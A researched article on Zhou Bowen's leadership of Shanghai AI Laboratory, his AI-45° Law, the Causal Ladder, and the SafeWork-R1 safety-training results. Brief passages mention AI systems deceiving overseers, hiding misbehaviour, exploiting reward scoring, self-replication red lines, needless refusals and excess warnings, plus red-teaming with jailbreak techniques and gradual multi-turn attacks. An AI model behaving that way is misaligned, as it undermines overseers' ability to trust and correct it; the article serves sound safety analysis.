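# Zhou Bowen as director of Shanghai AI Laboratory: appointment, strategy and results

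## Zhou Bowen's career and the 2024 appointment

Zhou Bowen (周伯文) is a computer scientist who became director and chief scientist of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China, in 2024. He had spent most of his career in industry, first at IBM in the United States and then at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. The laboratory builds large AI models, and under Zhou it has a declared goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at human level or above. Zhou argues that AI safety should improve at the same pace as capability, a principle he calls the AI-45° Law. TIME's *Zhou Bowen* (2026), an entry in the magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, reports that he also chairs a new working group at China's cybersecurity standards body. It is harder to establish how much he has shaped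 the laboratory's present direction, because its researchers were already releasing large models and testing them for safety before he arrived.

### The laboratory and its previous director

Gong Zheng, then acting mayor of Shanghai, unveiled the laboratory on 11 July 2020 at the city's yearly World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC). The China Daily article *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020) reports that companies and funds signed investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan at the same ceremony. The laboratory was thus part of a larger push by the city to build an AI industry.

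Shanghai AI Laboratory describes itself as a "national-level new-type research institute", a Chinese category of research body with separate legal status and looser rules on hiring and funding than older state institutes have. In the same short description, it lists broad aims in original theory, key technologies, and impact on industry, healthcare and education, but does not mention AGI or safety. MERICS's *Profile*, a short piece by a Berlin think tank that studies China, places the laboratory among the state-backed institutes at the front of advanced AI development in China, and contrasts this with the United States, where large companies lead. The *Profile* is right about state support, but the contrast is too simple, since companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba make China's best-known models.

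Tang Xiao'ou was director until he died on 15 December 2023, according to SenseTime's *Passing Away of Prof. Tang Xiao’ou* (2023). He was better known as the founder of SenseTime, a Shanghai company. Reuters' *Founder of China AI software developer SenseTime, Tang Xiaoou, dies* (2023) attributes its growth to public and private demand for facial recognition. Tang was 55, and after his sudden death SenseTime's shares had their worst fall in more than a year, as Chan and Cheng reported in *China ‘AI dragon’ SenseTime plunges* (2023). He had also helped to set up Shanghai's city-level AI laboratories and often spoke at the opening of WAIC, according to the Shanghai government's *SenseTime founder Tang Xiao'ou passes away* (2023). Tang was probably also the first director, as many people believe, but the only source that states this explicitly is an unsigned web index, labindex's *Zhou Bowen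 (周伯文)*, and the reports from December 2023 simply call him director.

The laboratory is also called Pujiang Laboratory, which can confuse readers of Chinese coverage. SenseTime's obituary for Tang listed him as director of both "Pujiang Lab" and Shanghai AI Lab, as if these were two posts. In July 2026, National Business Daily reporter 黄 (2026) introduced Zhou in *WAIC大咖说* as chief scientist of Pujiang Laboratory. Two months later, China Science Daily reporter 江 (2026) introduced him in *周伯文：科学研究是下一个编程* as director and chief scientist of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Journalists use the two names for the same research programme, regardless of the legal arrangement behind them.

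### IBM, 2003 to 2017

Zhou studied at the University of Science and Technology of China and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and did his doctoral work in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Colorado. According to *Bowen Zhou*, his CV on the website of Tsinghua University, his current employer, he worked at IBM from March 2003 to September 2017. He rose from research scientist to director at IBM Research and became chief scientist of the Watson Group, the division that sold IBM's language and question-answering technology. *周伯文*, a separate Tsinghua profile, says he directed the AI Foundation Lab. A news report from the business service Yicai, reposted by Tsinghua, describes him as president of IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center. Neither the CV nor the profile supports this, and the report seems to confuse the research centre with the Watson Group.

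The best-known paper from these years is *A Structured Self-Attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017), by Lin, Feng and colleagues, with Zhou sixth of seven authors. It deals with how to turn a sentence into numbers that a program can work with. A recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, goes through it in both directions and produces one vector per word. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix H. The method then computes

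A = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁Hᵀ)) and M = AH,

where W₁ and W₂ are weights that the system learns. Each row of A is a set of weights over the words, adding up to one, so each row of M is an average of the word vectors with the emphasis on different words. A penalty on the size of AAᵀ − I during training keeps the rows from all settling on the same words. The result is a table of several views of the sentence, where earlier methods had squeezed it into a single vector.

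This resembles the "multi-head attention" in the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which Google researchers published later in 2017. Tsinghua University's *Foundational AI theory and core frontier technologies*, a list of Zhou's selected work, says the Transformer "adopted" the mechanism. TsinghuaC3I's *Bowen Zhou*, the biography on his research group's site, says more mildly that the work "anticipated" some of the key ideas. The milder claim is the better one. The Transformer's inventors cited the paper as one of several earlier uses of self-attention, but their design compares every word with every other word and drops the recurrent network, and the earlier sentence method does neither.

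Zhou also dates his thinking about general AI to the IBM period. Reporting on a speech he gave in July 2024, the Huanqiu journalist 郑 (2024) wrote in *WAIC 2024| 专家:通专融合是通往通用人工智能的战略路径* that in 2015 and 2016 Zhou had distinguished narrow AI from "broad" AI and had called broad AI a necessary step towards AGI. By broad AI he meant systems that learn from raw data without human labels and that generate content as well as classify it. If the dates are right, the core of his later programme is older than his connection with the laboratory. However, he was recalling this eight years later, when the prediction had already come true and was easy to claim.

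### JD.com, Frontis.ai and Tsinghua

JD.com's founder, Richard Liu, recruited Zhou in September 2017, and Zhou reported directly to him, according to Pandaily's *JD.com*. (An author page at the World Economic Forum gives the month as October.) Zhou was founding dean of the company's AI research institute, and later a senior vice president, president of JD Cloud & AI and chairman of the group's technology committee. The committee drew up technical plans for the whole company and pooled resources across its retail, logistics and finance businesses, according to Yang's *In-Depth Report* (2021) on JD.com's corporate blog. By the end of 2020 JD.com had more than 18,000 research and development staff. Zhou therefore had experience setting a technical agenda for a large organisation before he came to the laboratory.

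Zhou had also adopted the word "trustworthy" by 2019, when he proposed six principles for "Trustworthy AI": fairness, accountability, value alignment, robustness, reproducibility and explainability. Alignment, a term that recurs throughout the later programme, means getting an AI system to behave in line with human intentions and values. Zhou called the first three principles a matter of social responsibility and the other three technical challenges. He told Yang that trust was not a "single-point issue" and that a system had to be trustworthy from end to end.

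*Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices*, a survey by Li, Qi and colleagues with Zhou as last author, develops this idea at length. They posted a first version in October 2021, in Zhou's last weeks at JD.com, and ACM Computing Surveys published it in 2023. The survey follows an AI system from data collection to monitoring of the finished product, and describes what engineers can do at each stage about problems such as bias, leaks of private data and inputs designed to fool the system.

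Zhou's interest in AI safety therefore goes back at least five years before his appointment, but the kind of safety was different. JD.com used AI to recommend products to shoppers and to find defects on production lines, and the six principles suit a company responsible for such systems. None of them specifically addresses AI that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon, which are central worries in the debate about AGI.

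Zhou left JD.com in November 2021 and founded a start-up, Frontis.ai (衔远科技), the next month. Tsinghua's list of his selected papers and models includes nothing under the company's name. His CV lists him as founder from December 2021 to "Now", alongside the directorship, and the research group's biography still listed the role in August 2026. Founders keep that title even after leaving a company, so these listings do not show whether Zhou still manages the company or owns part of it. Tang, too, was the founder of a private AI company while directing the laboratory.

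Tsinghua announced Zhou's tenured professorship in electronic engineering on 30 May 2022, according to Yicai Global's *Former Head of JD.Com’s AI Research Institute Becomes Professor at Tsinghua University*. The laboratory's later work on science follows directly from one paper from his time there. In *Large Language Models are Zero Shot Hypothesis Proposers* (November 2023), Qi, Zhang and colleagues, including Zhou, collected pairs of background facts and hypotheses from biomedical papers and sorted them by publication date. They then gave language models the background from papers too recent to have been in the training data and asked for a hypothesis. Some of the answers matched what the papers had proposed. In the July 2024 speech, which he gave as the laboratory's director, Zhou cited a very similar result as early evidence that general AI could help with discovery, though the work had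 apparently begun in his university group.

### When the appointment took effect

Sources disagree about when Zhou took over. His CV lists him as director and chief scientist from 1 April 2024, while MERICS lists him as head of the laboratory "since July". Huanqiu and the Xinmin Evening News (郜, 叶 and colleagues, 2024, *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信*) both used his new title on 4 July 2024, the day he spoke at WAIC. Web searches bring up no official announcement or earlier use of the title, though the laboratory may have posted a notice on its own website.

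Zhou more likely became director in April than in July. MERICS probably took its July date from his first big public appearance in the role, since it calls his WAIC speech "inaugural". The CV presumably comes from Zhou or his office. Its dates are approximate, since every post begins and ends on the first of a month, and the JD.com start date may be off by a few weeks. But an error of three months would be surprising. The laboratory had no permanent director for about three and a half months after Tang's death if Zhou started in April, or for more than six if he started in July.

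Because the date Zhou took over is uncertain, anything the laboratory finished between April and July 2024 may have come out before he became director. Large models also take months to train, so releases from the middle of 2024 are weak evidence of his influence. A bigger problem is that there is no public statement of who chose Zhou or what they asked him to do. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether he set the new course or the laboratory's backers picked him to carry out one they had already decided on.

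### What the laboratory had done before Zhou

The idea of building general AI was present at the laboratory before Zhou arrived. In July 2021 the laboratory released OpenXLab, an open-source platform that included tools for decision-making AI. Jin (2021), in *Shanghai AI Lab Releases OpenXLab*, reported that Liu Yu, one of the laboratory's scientists, said at the time that such AI was necessary for reaching general-purpose AI. This was only one scientist's remark at a product launch, which is far from a research programme.

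By early 2024 the laboratory also had a competitive family of language models. Cai, Cao and colleagues described the newest, InternLM2, in the *InternLM2 Technical Report*, dated 26 March 2024, six days before the start date in Zhou's CV. InternLM2 is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. It came in three sizes, the largest with 20 billion parameters. The report discusses alignment at length. Like most developers, the team used human preferences to train the model. A second "reward" model scores the language model's answers, and the language model is trained to produce answers with high scores. Preferences can conflict, since the most helpful answer to a dangerous question is also the most harmful. The team therefore used a single reward model that applies different standards depending on the instruction it receives. They also trained the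 language model in several rounds to stop it from exploiting flaws in the scoring.

The laboratory's researchers had also published safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method for comparing models. FLAMES (November 2023), by Huang, Liu and colleagues, has 2,251 prompts in Chinese, most of them with hidden harmful intent, that test fairness, safety, morality, data protection and respect for the law. The best model, Anthropic's Claude, gave harmless answers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4 about 39%. SALAD-Bench (February 2024), by Li, Dong and colleagues, has some 21,000 basic questions in 66 categories of harm. It also includes versions of the questions reworked with known techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. MERICS, writing after Zhou had taken over, cited the laboratory's benchmarks for value alignment, resistance to attack and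 dangerous misuse as a sign of its strength in safety. FLAMES and SALAD-Bench, both published before his appointment, already fit much of that description.

Lin Dahua, a senior scientist at the laboratory, co-wrote the InternLM2 report and both benchmark papers, FLAMES and SALAD-Bench. Zhou was not an author of any of the three. He took over a safety team that had already published its own work, and some of its researchers went on to work with him. Wang Yingchun, who co-wrote FLAMES, also co-wrote the 2024 paper on the AI-45° Law. Shao Jing, who co-wrote SALAD-Bench, helped write the laboratory's 2025 report on frontier risks.

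These early benchmarks are fairly narrow. They test how a chatbot answers harmful questions, but not what an AI agent does when it acts by itself over many steps, or whether a model would deceive the people overseeing it. The laboratory's researchers also did not present them as parts of a single plan linking safety to progress towards AGI. These are the areas to examine for a change after April 2024.

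Official descriptions of Zhou's record don't help much in establishing what he did. In its list of his selected work, Tsinghua credits him with leading the team behind InternVL, the laboratory's open models for images and text, and dates the series from 2022 to 2025. The first InternVL paper, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, came out in December 2023, more than three months before the earliest date for his appointment. He may well have led the later versions, but Tsinghua credits him with the whole series.

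## The case Zhou made for general AI and for safety that keeps pace

Zhou gave two speeches at WAIC on 4 July 2024. At the science forum he described how he thought researchers could reach AGI, and at the plenary session he argued that safety had fallen behind capability and had to catch up. The speeches are harder to reconcile than they look, because the AGI plan aims to make AI more capable sooner, when by his own account capability was already ahead.

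### A road to AGI with two dimensions

According to 郑, Zhou began the first speech with the history of the field. Deep Blue beat the best human players at chess and AlphaGo beat them at Go, but neither could do anything else. After the Transformer appeared in 2017, large models could deal with almost any subject, but their expertise in particular fields improved slowly while training them took ever more energy and data. Zhou concluded that progress toward AGI has two dimensions, breadth and expertise, and that developers should pursue both, an approach he called general-specialist integration (通专融合).

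His target was a single system that outperforms 90% of professionals and still generalises broadly. He argued that AI becomes much more valuable at that point because it has more uses and can start improving itself earlier. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) defined this target more precisely that same month. It used an existing scale that ranks AI systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. A "specialized generalist" has to reach the 90th percentile in at least one field, but elsewhere it only has to match an unskilled person. According to the paper, ChatGPT already met the general half of that definition, so the difficulty lay in reaching expert level.

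Later stages are more demanding. A "competent" system would master about 20% of everyday tasks, and an "expert" one about 90%. The 20% comes from the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that a fifth of causes produce four fifths of effects. From this the authors infer that a fifth of skills would cover nearly 80% of situations. That is a guess about how human work divides up, so the "competent" stage is loosely defined.

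Zhou described three layers of technical work. The foundation layer consists of general models, which the laboratory wanted to improve through cleaner data, synthetic data and more efficient training. He placed InternLM and InternVL in this layer, both of which began before he arrived. In the fusion layer, general and specialist models learn from each other, with more detailed feedback than a simple right or wrong. This layer also combines fast, intuitive responses with slow deliberation, the "System 1" and "System 2" of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In the interaction layer, an AI system explores a real or simulated world and learns from the results of its actions. Zhou's example was a simulated training ground the laboratory had built for robots.

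Two years later, at WAIC in July 2026, Zhou said that AI's success rate on programming tasks had risen from about 5% to 88% in a year, according to *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (龙 and 王, 2026). On end-to-end scientific discovery, the best models completed 3% of tasks, a figure that had barely moved in 18 months. Zhou attributed the difference to feedback, since a program can be checked in seconds while an experiment may take months. The two percentages come from different kinds of task, so their sizes are not really comparable, but the difference in trend supports his emphasis on feedback in the interaction layer. It fits less well with the claim that expertise lags in large models generally, because models gained expertise very fast in programming, where checking is quick.

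Zhou seems to have brought the idea to the laboratory. His two co-authors gave Tsinghua as their affiliation, and he traced the underlying distinction between narrow and broad AI to his IBM years. He has since broadened the term. 范 and 江 (2026) reported in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* that in 2026 he also used it for companies that combine a general model with their own private systems. That is sensible business advice but has little to do with a route to AGI.

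Zhang and colleagues describe their aim as a "self-reinforcing AGI acceleration path". They include alignment with human values among the abilities such a system needs. But it would be hardest for safety work to keep up with a system that speeds up its own progress.

### The AI-45° Law

In the plenary speech, Zhou showed a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. He said capability was growing exponentially, while safety techniques such as guardrails and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, were fragmented and developers mostly applied them after building the model. 郜 and colleagues reported that he blamed this gap on much lower investment in safety. Safety research was less systematic than capability research and had fewer skilled people, less computing power and weaker commercial incentives.

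Zhou's answer was the AI-45° Law, under which safety and capability should advance roughly along a 45° line over the long term. Short-term swings are acceptable, but development should not stay below the line for long. It should not stay above the line for long either, because that would hold back development and industrial use.

By the next day, colleagues at the laboratory were explaining the rule in public. At a forum hosted by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, Wang Yingchun described it as a ratio of about 1:1 between capabilities and safety measures (Concordia AI, 2024). In his closing remarks, Zhou called for balanced investment in the two. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua proposed spending 10% of AI research and development on safety, and Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported one-third. Concordia AI reports no such figure from Zhou. A 1:1 ratio of results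 does not necessarily require equal spending, since safety might need more than half the money if its problems are harder.

Zhou was still making the same criticism in 2026. Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) describes his article in the official magazine of China's internet regulator, where he complained that companies build models first and add guardrails later.

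Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) turned the speech into a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law*, that December, with Zhou as last of the four authors. In their version, the rule is that capability and safety should develop at the same rate. They add two kinds of limit. A red line marks irreversible, catastrophic harm and must never be crossed. A yellow line comes earlier, as a warning that capability is starting to outrun safety while developers still have time to act.

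Chinese and Western scientists had already used the term "red line" at a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In March 2024 they agreed, for example, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Zhou spoke at the Venice meeting that September, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025). The paper's limits therefore draw considerably on an international discussion, though the laboratory came up with the 45° line itself.

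### The Causal Ladder and the five levels

Because the law gives only a direction, Zhou proposed a method for following it, the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation.

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect onto three rungs. The lowest, association, is about what seeing one thing tells us about another. For example, a falling barometer means that rain is likely. The next, intervention, is about what happens if we do something. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand won't bring rain. The highest, the counterfactual, is about what would have happened if we had acted differently.

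Each layer of the laboratory's ladder corresponds to one of these rungs:

| Layer | Pearl's question | Example of a method |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate alignment | What if I see this? | Training a model on human preferences, so that it learns which answers tend to win approval |
| Intervention | What if I do this? | Changing a model's internal parts to find out which of them cause unsafe behaviour |
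| Reflection | What if I had acted differently? | Training a model to compare the consequences of its possible actions before it acts |

Zhou said in July 2024 that the field was mostly on the bottom layer, with some attempts at the middle one. As examples of where AI then stood, Yang and colleagues cited Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, the laboratory's own InternLM and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering.

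The comparison with Pearl is looser than the name implies. Pearl's rungs are mathematically separate, because data from a lower rung generally can't settle a question on a higher one. Nobody has shown anything similar for safety methods. Preference training is also a doubtful fit for the lowest rung, since scoring a model's answers and adjusting the model to match is already a kind of intervention. The top rung isn't safer in every respect, because a system that can work out the consequences of its actions may also work out which of them its overseers would notice. The ladder is useful mainly as an agenda for moving research from adjusting a model's answers towards finding out what causes them.

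The paper also defines five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. A medical system, for example, should read a scan correctly, reach its diagnosis by sound steps and recommend a safe treatment. If it monitors patients by itself, it should stay reliable without someone checking each action, and if it works with doctors and other AI systems, the whole group should behave safely. The levels describe what people might trust a system to do, while the ladder describes how researchers try to make it trustworthy, so a model may well rank high on one and low on the other.

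### What equal growth leaves out

If safety and capability grow at the same rate, as recommended in the paper, the gap between them does not close. Suppose capability stands at 80 and safety at 40 on a common scale. If both rise by 10 points a year, they reach 130 and 90 after five years, and the gap is still 40. If both instead grow by 10% a year, the gap widens to about 64 over the same period.

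*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, contains the general version of this point. On a fixed common scale, the gap between capability and control widens when capability grows faster. Whether a given gap is dangerous also depends on the safety margins that already exist. Equal growth is therefore enough only if the starting position was acceptable, and Zhou's own diagnosis was that it wasn't. (Whether anyone can put safety and capability on a common scale at all is a separate problem, which the laboratory's experiments had to face.)

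The speech is better than the paper on this point. Zhou said that development should not stay below the line for long, and a system at 80 for capability and 40 for safety is below it. On that reading, safety has to grow faster than capability until the system reaches the line, and only then do equal rates make sense. In the example, closing the gap in five years would take 18 points of safety a year against 10 of capability. This reading also makes sense of Zhou's call in the speech for an approach that puts safety first while protecting long-term progress in capability, since safety would have priority until it caught up.

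That reading is charitable, though. Zhou did not say how long "long" is, and in the reported speeches he did not propose slowing capability down if safety failed to catch up. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on AI that acts in the physical world, also adopts the law in symmetrical form, with the wording that neither side should persistently outpace the other. This version does not address an existing gap either.

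There is also some reason to expect safety to advance more slowly than capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that as AI takes over more of AI research, safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. A model that hides its misbehaviour can make safety appear to improve when it hasn't. The laboratory's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) offers evidence that training can improve both together in one model, but this doesn't show that they will improve at the same speed across an industry.

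### Whether there can be too much safety

The upper limit is the oddest part of the law. Engineers routinely build bridges to carry far more than the expected load, and nobody considers the extra strength a flaw. Zhou's vertical axis represents measures such as testing, guardrails and evaluation. If researchers understood these better than current models required, they would be ready for the next generation.

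The limit makes more sense if "safety" means restriction. A chatbot that refuses ordinary medical questions is less useful to people without making them much safer, and a developer that uses most of its computing power to guard against dangers its models can't yet pose has less left for useful work. A company that holds back for too long may also fall behind a less careful rival. These drawbacks are real, but they come from particular measures, and a point above a line on a graph doesn't show whether any of them have occurred.

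The 45° line also treats errors on either side alike, though they aren't equally serious. *R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later position paper from the laboratory with Zhou as last author, says that staying below the line increases the risk of "catastrophic misalignment", while rising above it "may unnecessarily stall innovation". A rule based on those descriptions ought to lean towards safety, because a delay can usually be made up later and a catastrophe can't.

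Politics probably explains part of the symmetry. Chinese leaders have long described their policy as coordinating development and security, and in 2026 Zhou praised the consistency of that strategy. The head of a state-backed laboratory would have had trouble promoting a rule that left out development.

Even a developer that accepted both limits might be unable to keep them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a frontier AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and asks whether the company can stay under a ceiling on risk and also meet a deadline for progress. That depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. If it is unproductive, staying under the same ceiling can require years of delay. A developer following the AI-45° Law faces the same problem. When safety research goes badly,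 the developer has to fall below the line or hold capability back, and the law does not specify how long it should accept the delay.

### Safety at every step

The best reply to these objections is to stop comparing speeds and require each new system to be safe enough before development continues. Sun and colleagues came close to this in September 2025 with what they call "safe-by-coevolution". They define a safety margin, M, as the set of conditions under which a system counts as safe. They then make two assumptions. The first is that at some time t₀ developers can build a system A that is verifiably inside M. The other is that a method exists for upgrading any safe system so that the next version is safe too:

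if Aₜ is in M, then Aₜ₊₁ is in M.

By induction, every later version is safe. This removes the problem of the inherited gap, because a system at 80 and 40 can't enter the process unless it already meets the standard.

The proof is valid but very short, and its conclusion depends entirely on its assumptions. Sun and colleagues describe leading models as far more capable than safe, so it is unclear which system could serve as the starting point. The upgrade assumption is even harder to meet, because every upgrade has to preserve safety. If each upgrade independently had a 99% chance of doing so, the chance of getting through 100 upgrades without a failure would be about 37%.

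Their proposed design, R²AI ("resistant and resilient AI"), is meant to make the upgrade assumption more plausible. A fast model filters routine threats and a slower one reasons about difficult cases, much like System 1 and System 2 in the plan for general AI. Both train against an automated attacker in a "safety wind tunnel", where a verifier checks whether the attacks succeed, and problems from real use feed back into the tests. The paper also extends the Causal Ladder to five levels by dividing reflection into imitating safe behaviour, adapting safeguards through experience and proving mathematically that they work. It reports no experimental results for R²AI.

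The authors propose that if a system crosses a red line, developers should halt it, redefine the safety margin and rebuild from an earlier version that they trust. This is an advance on the original law, which had nothing comparable. But it works only for failures that people notice in time and can undo, and the authors concede that a single catastrophic failure could be irreversible. The power to redefine the margin also needs some safeguards, because a developer under commercial pressure could loosen the margin.

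Zhou put the same idea more simply in July 2026. 范 and 江 reported that he now preferred to compare development and safety to mountain climbing, where each step up needs a secure foothold, rather than to a tug-of-war. He said climbers shouldn't ignore danger to reach the summit or stand still for the sake of safety. The comparison improves on the graph in one respect, because a foothold can't be too secure and climbers are too cautious only if they refuse to move. But it leaves out that climbers often turn back when there is no next foothold.

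He was stricter at the main forum of the same conference, where he said people should never hand over agency to AI faster than they can verify it, according to 界面新闻's *周伯文：AI可以代表人行动，但不能代表人负责* (2026). This limit allows verification to run ahead of use. However, it applies to how much people let AI do for them, so a laboratory could follow it strictly while building more capable models as fast as it liked.

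## What the laboratory's safety experiments found

In July 2025, a year after his WAIC speeches, Zhou's laboratory published two pieces of work that put his argument into practice. SafeWork-R1 is a model trained to become safer and more capable at the same time. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI, is a method for judging when a model's abilities have become dangerous. Zhou was scientific director of both SafeWork-R1 and the first report to apply the framework, according to their contributor lists, which define the role as strategic and organisational. Lu Chaochao, a co-author of the AI-45° paper, led the technical work on SafeWork-R1 and, with Shao Jing, on the risk report.

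### How the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1

The team started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that handles text and images, and trained it further with a method they call SafeLadder. This is somewhat at odds with Zhou's complaint that companies build models first and add safety later, because SafeLadder also starts with a finished model. However, SafeLadder changes how the model reasons, while a guardrail only filters its output.

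The recipe depends on three "verifiers", separate models that score answers during training. The safety verifier was trained on answers that people had sorted into six categories, including unsafe, safe with a warning, and needlessly refused, so it can mark down excessive caution as well as harm. The value verifier, trained on about 80,000 examples covering more than 70 kinds of situation, rates an answer as ethically good or bad and can explain the rating. The knowledge verifier is meant to mark down lucky guesses. To train it, the team asked models the same question several times, and if the answers varied, they treated even a correct one as a bad example.

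*SafeWork-R1* describes four stages of training:

1. The model imitates worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, many of them written by more capable models.
2. It then learns by reinforcement, from the scores its own answers receive. The team trained general ability first, and then general ability, safety and values together.
3. The model learns to reason more briefly. For general questions, the method sorts its attempts by length and gives the shorter half an advantage.
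4. It learns to search the web, read what it finds and state how confident it is in its answer.

The order within the second stage matters. The team had noticed that a model tends to forget its safety training if it learns harder tasks afterwards, so they put capability first and brought safety in once the general skills were there. The score in this stage is a weighted sum,

R = w₁R_visual + w₂R_helpful + w₃R_format + w₄R_task,

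which rewards attention to the image, helpfulness, a clear structure and success at the particular task, including the task of being safe. The weights are of similar size so that no single aim dominates.

The third stage came from the observation that a model's reasoning about a harmful question often contains sensitive material, even if the final answer is safe. Shorter reasoning leaves less room for this material, and the team found that training for brevity also improved scores on safety and values.

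In the fourth stage, accuracy and honesty about uncertainty pull against each other, because a model rewarded only for correct answers tends to become overconfident. The team therefore set a minimum for reliability, η = 0.9, and let the weight on reliability, λ, adjust itself:

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ exp(β(η − U)),

where U is the model's current reliability and β controls the speed of adjustment. If U falls below the target, the weight grows, and if U rises above it, the weight shrinks. This worked well. Across four search benchmarks, accuracy rose from 26% to 43%, while the share of answers that were wrong but confident fell from 43% to 8%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was more accurate, at 49%, but it was confidently wrong 46% of the time.

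### Results against the base model

The laboratory's headline figures are an average improvement of 46.54% on safety benchmarks and 13.45% on seven general ones. The scores behind them look like this:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Base model | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful requests that combine text and images | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench | Whether a request is safe in the situation pictured | 53.8 | 74.8 |
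| SIUO | Text and images that are harmless apart but risky together | 38.2 | 90.5 |
| XSTest-Safe | Willingness to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| FLAMES | Chinese prompts, most with hidden harmful intent | 39.1 | 65.3 |
| Five reasoning tests (average) | Mathematics, science and exam questions | 61.2 | 68.9 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 86.3 | 74.9 |

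The headline figures are relative gains, not percentage points. The average score rose by 25.8 points on the first four tests and by 15 points on the two benchmarks for values, FLAMES and M³oralBench, so no average of points could reach 46.54. The mean relative gain across these six benchmarks is about 48%, close to the published number. SIUO raises the mean a lot because the base model did so badly there that its score more than doubled. Without SIUO, the mean is about 30%.

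The general gains are also uneven. Half of the improvement on the five reasoning tests came from one set of olympiad problems. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell by 11.4 points. The authors describe this as "no significant drop", but it is a large one, and following instructions is one of the main things people want from a model.

The laboratory's own staff helped build at least three of the benchmarks. Wang Yingchun, one of SafeWork-R1's technical co-leads, co-wrote FLAMES. Yang Chao, first author of the AI-45° paper, co-wrote MM-SafetyBench, and Lin Dahua co-wrote MM-IFEval, one of the seven general tests. The team also chose the risk categories in its safety training data to be consistent with the evaluation benchmarks, which makes high scores easier to get. But this can't explain all of the improvement, because the score also rose by 21 points on MSSBench, which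 other researchers built.

SafeWork-R1 averaged 89.2 on the four safety tests, ahead of GPT-4.1 (84.1), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (81.6) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (75.3). Gemini and Claude scored higher than SafeWork-R1 on general reasoning. Newer models have since superseded all three rivals, so the ranking does not show how SafeWork-R1 compares with today's systems.

The comparison with the base model has held up better over time, and the team repeated it with three other models. The SIUO score of InternVL3-78B, one of the laboratory's own models, rose from 44.2 to 86.3, while its scores on two of the general tests hardly changed. A version built on a DeepSeek model became much safer and improved on three general tests, but lost about a point on each of two others. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model.

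### Red-teaming and human evaluation

The team's red-teaming used about 30 known techniques for getting around safeguards, as well as automated attacks. SafeWork-R1 gave harmless responses to 95.4% of single-message attacks, compared with 79.4% for the base model. In longer conversations, where an attacker can work towards a harmful request gradually, the rate was 90.2%, compared with 60.6% for the base model and 81.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

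These figures need some caution because the laboratory scored the answers with its own safety verifier, which had also supplied rewards during training. A model trained to score well with a verifier will tend to do well when the same verifier is used to evaluate it. The team read some of the conversations themselves and found that when SafeWork-R1 produced harmful content, the verifier sometimes didn't give it a high harm score. They also noticed that the model added a lot of warnings. If the verifier treated warnings as a sign of safety, it would have overrated such answers, but the team didn't test this explanation.

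Another internal test was less favorable, with the model scoring 77.1 in ordinary use on 1,000 of the laboratory's own safety prompts. The score rose to 93.8 when additional models compared several possible continuations at each step and chose the best. Some of the safety the laboratory can offer therefore comes from extra checking while the model runs.

The human evaluation is weaker evidence. The laboratory recruited 243 people to talk to five models in random order and fill in a questionnaire about each, and 237 of them gave usable data. The team concluded that SafeWork-R1 was comparable to the leading models and better in some respects. They also reported that it "never" used deceptive strategies, but they based this on language-analysis software, which can classify a model's wording but can't establish whether the model misled anyone. To establish that, the team would have had to compare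 what the model told people with what was true or with what it had worked out internally.

The laboratory also found that at certain words, such as "remember" and "avoid", the model's internal state suddenly carried much more information about the safe answer it was heading towards. The team calls these "safety aha moments" and sees them as signs of an intrinsic safety mindset. But this is a correlation, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. To reach the second rung, intervention, the team would have to suppress those internal states and see whether unsafe answers came back.

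### Why the result has no angle

*SafeWork-R1* presents these gains as achieving the AI-45° Law. If you plot the headline figures as they stand on Zhou's graph of safety against capability, the angle is

arctan(46.54 / 13.45) ≈ 74°.

The 29° difference depends on the scale of the axes and the choice of tests, so it doesn't mean that the laboratory missed its target by that much. Stretching the capability axis by a factor of 3.46 would put the same result exactly on the 45° line. In percentage points, comparing the four safety tests with the five reasoning tests gives an angle of about 73°. Counting IFEval as a sixth general test raises the angle to 80°, while replacing the safety tests with the benchmarks for values lowers it to 63°.

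Plotting the scores themselves puts the base model (61.2 for capability, 63.4 for safety) already almost on the line. SafeWork-R1 (68.9 and 89.2) is far above it, in the region where Zhou warned that too much safety holds back development. Nobody at the laboratory concludes that SafeWork-R1 is too safe, and they are right not to, since a percentage on safety tests can't be compared directly with a percentage on reasoning tests. But without a common scale, there is also no way to tell whether any model is above, below or on the line.

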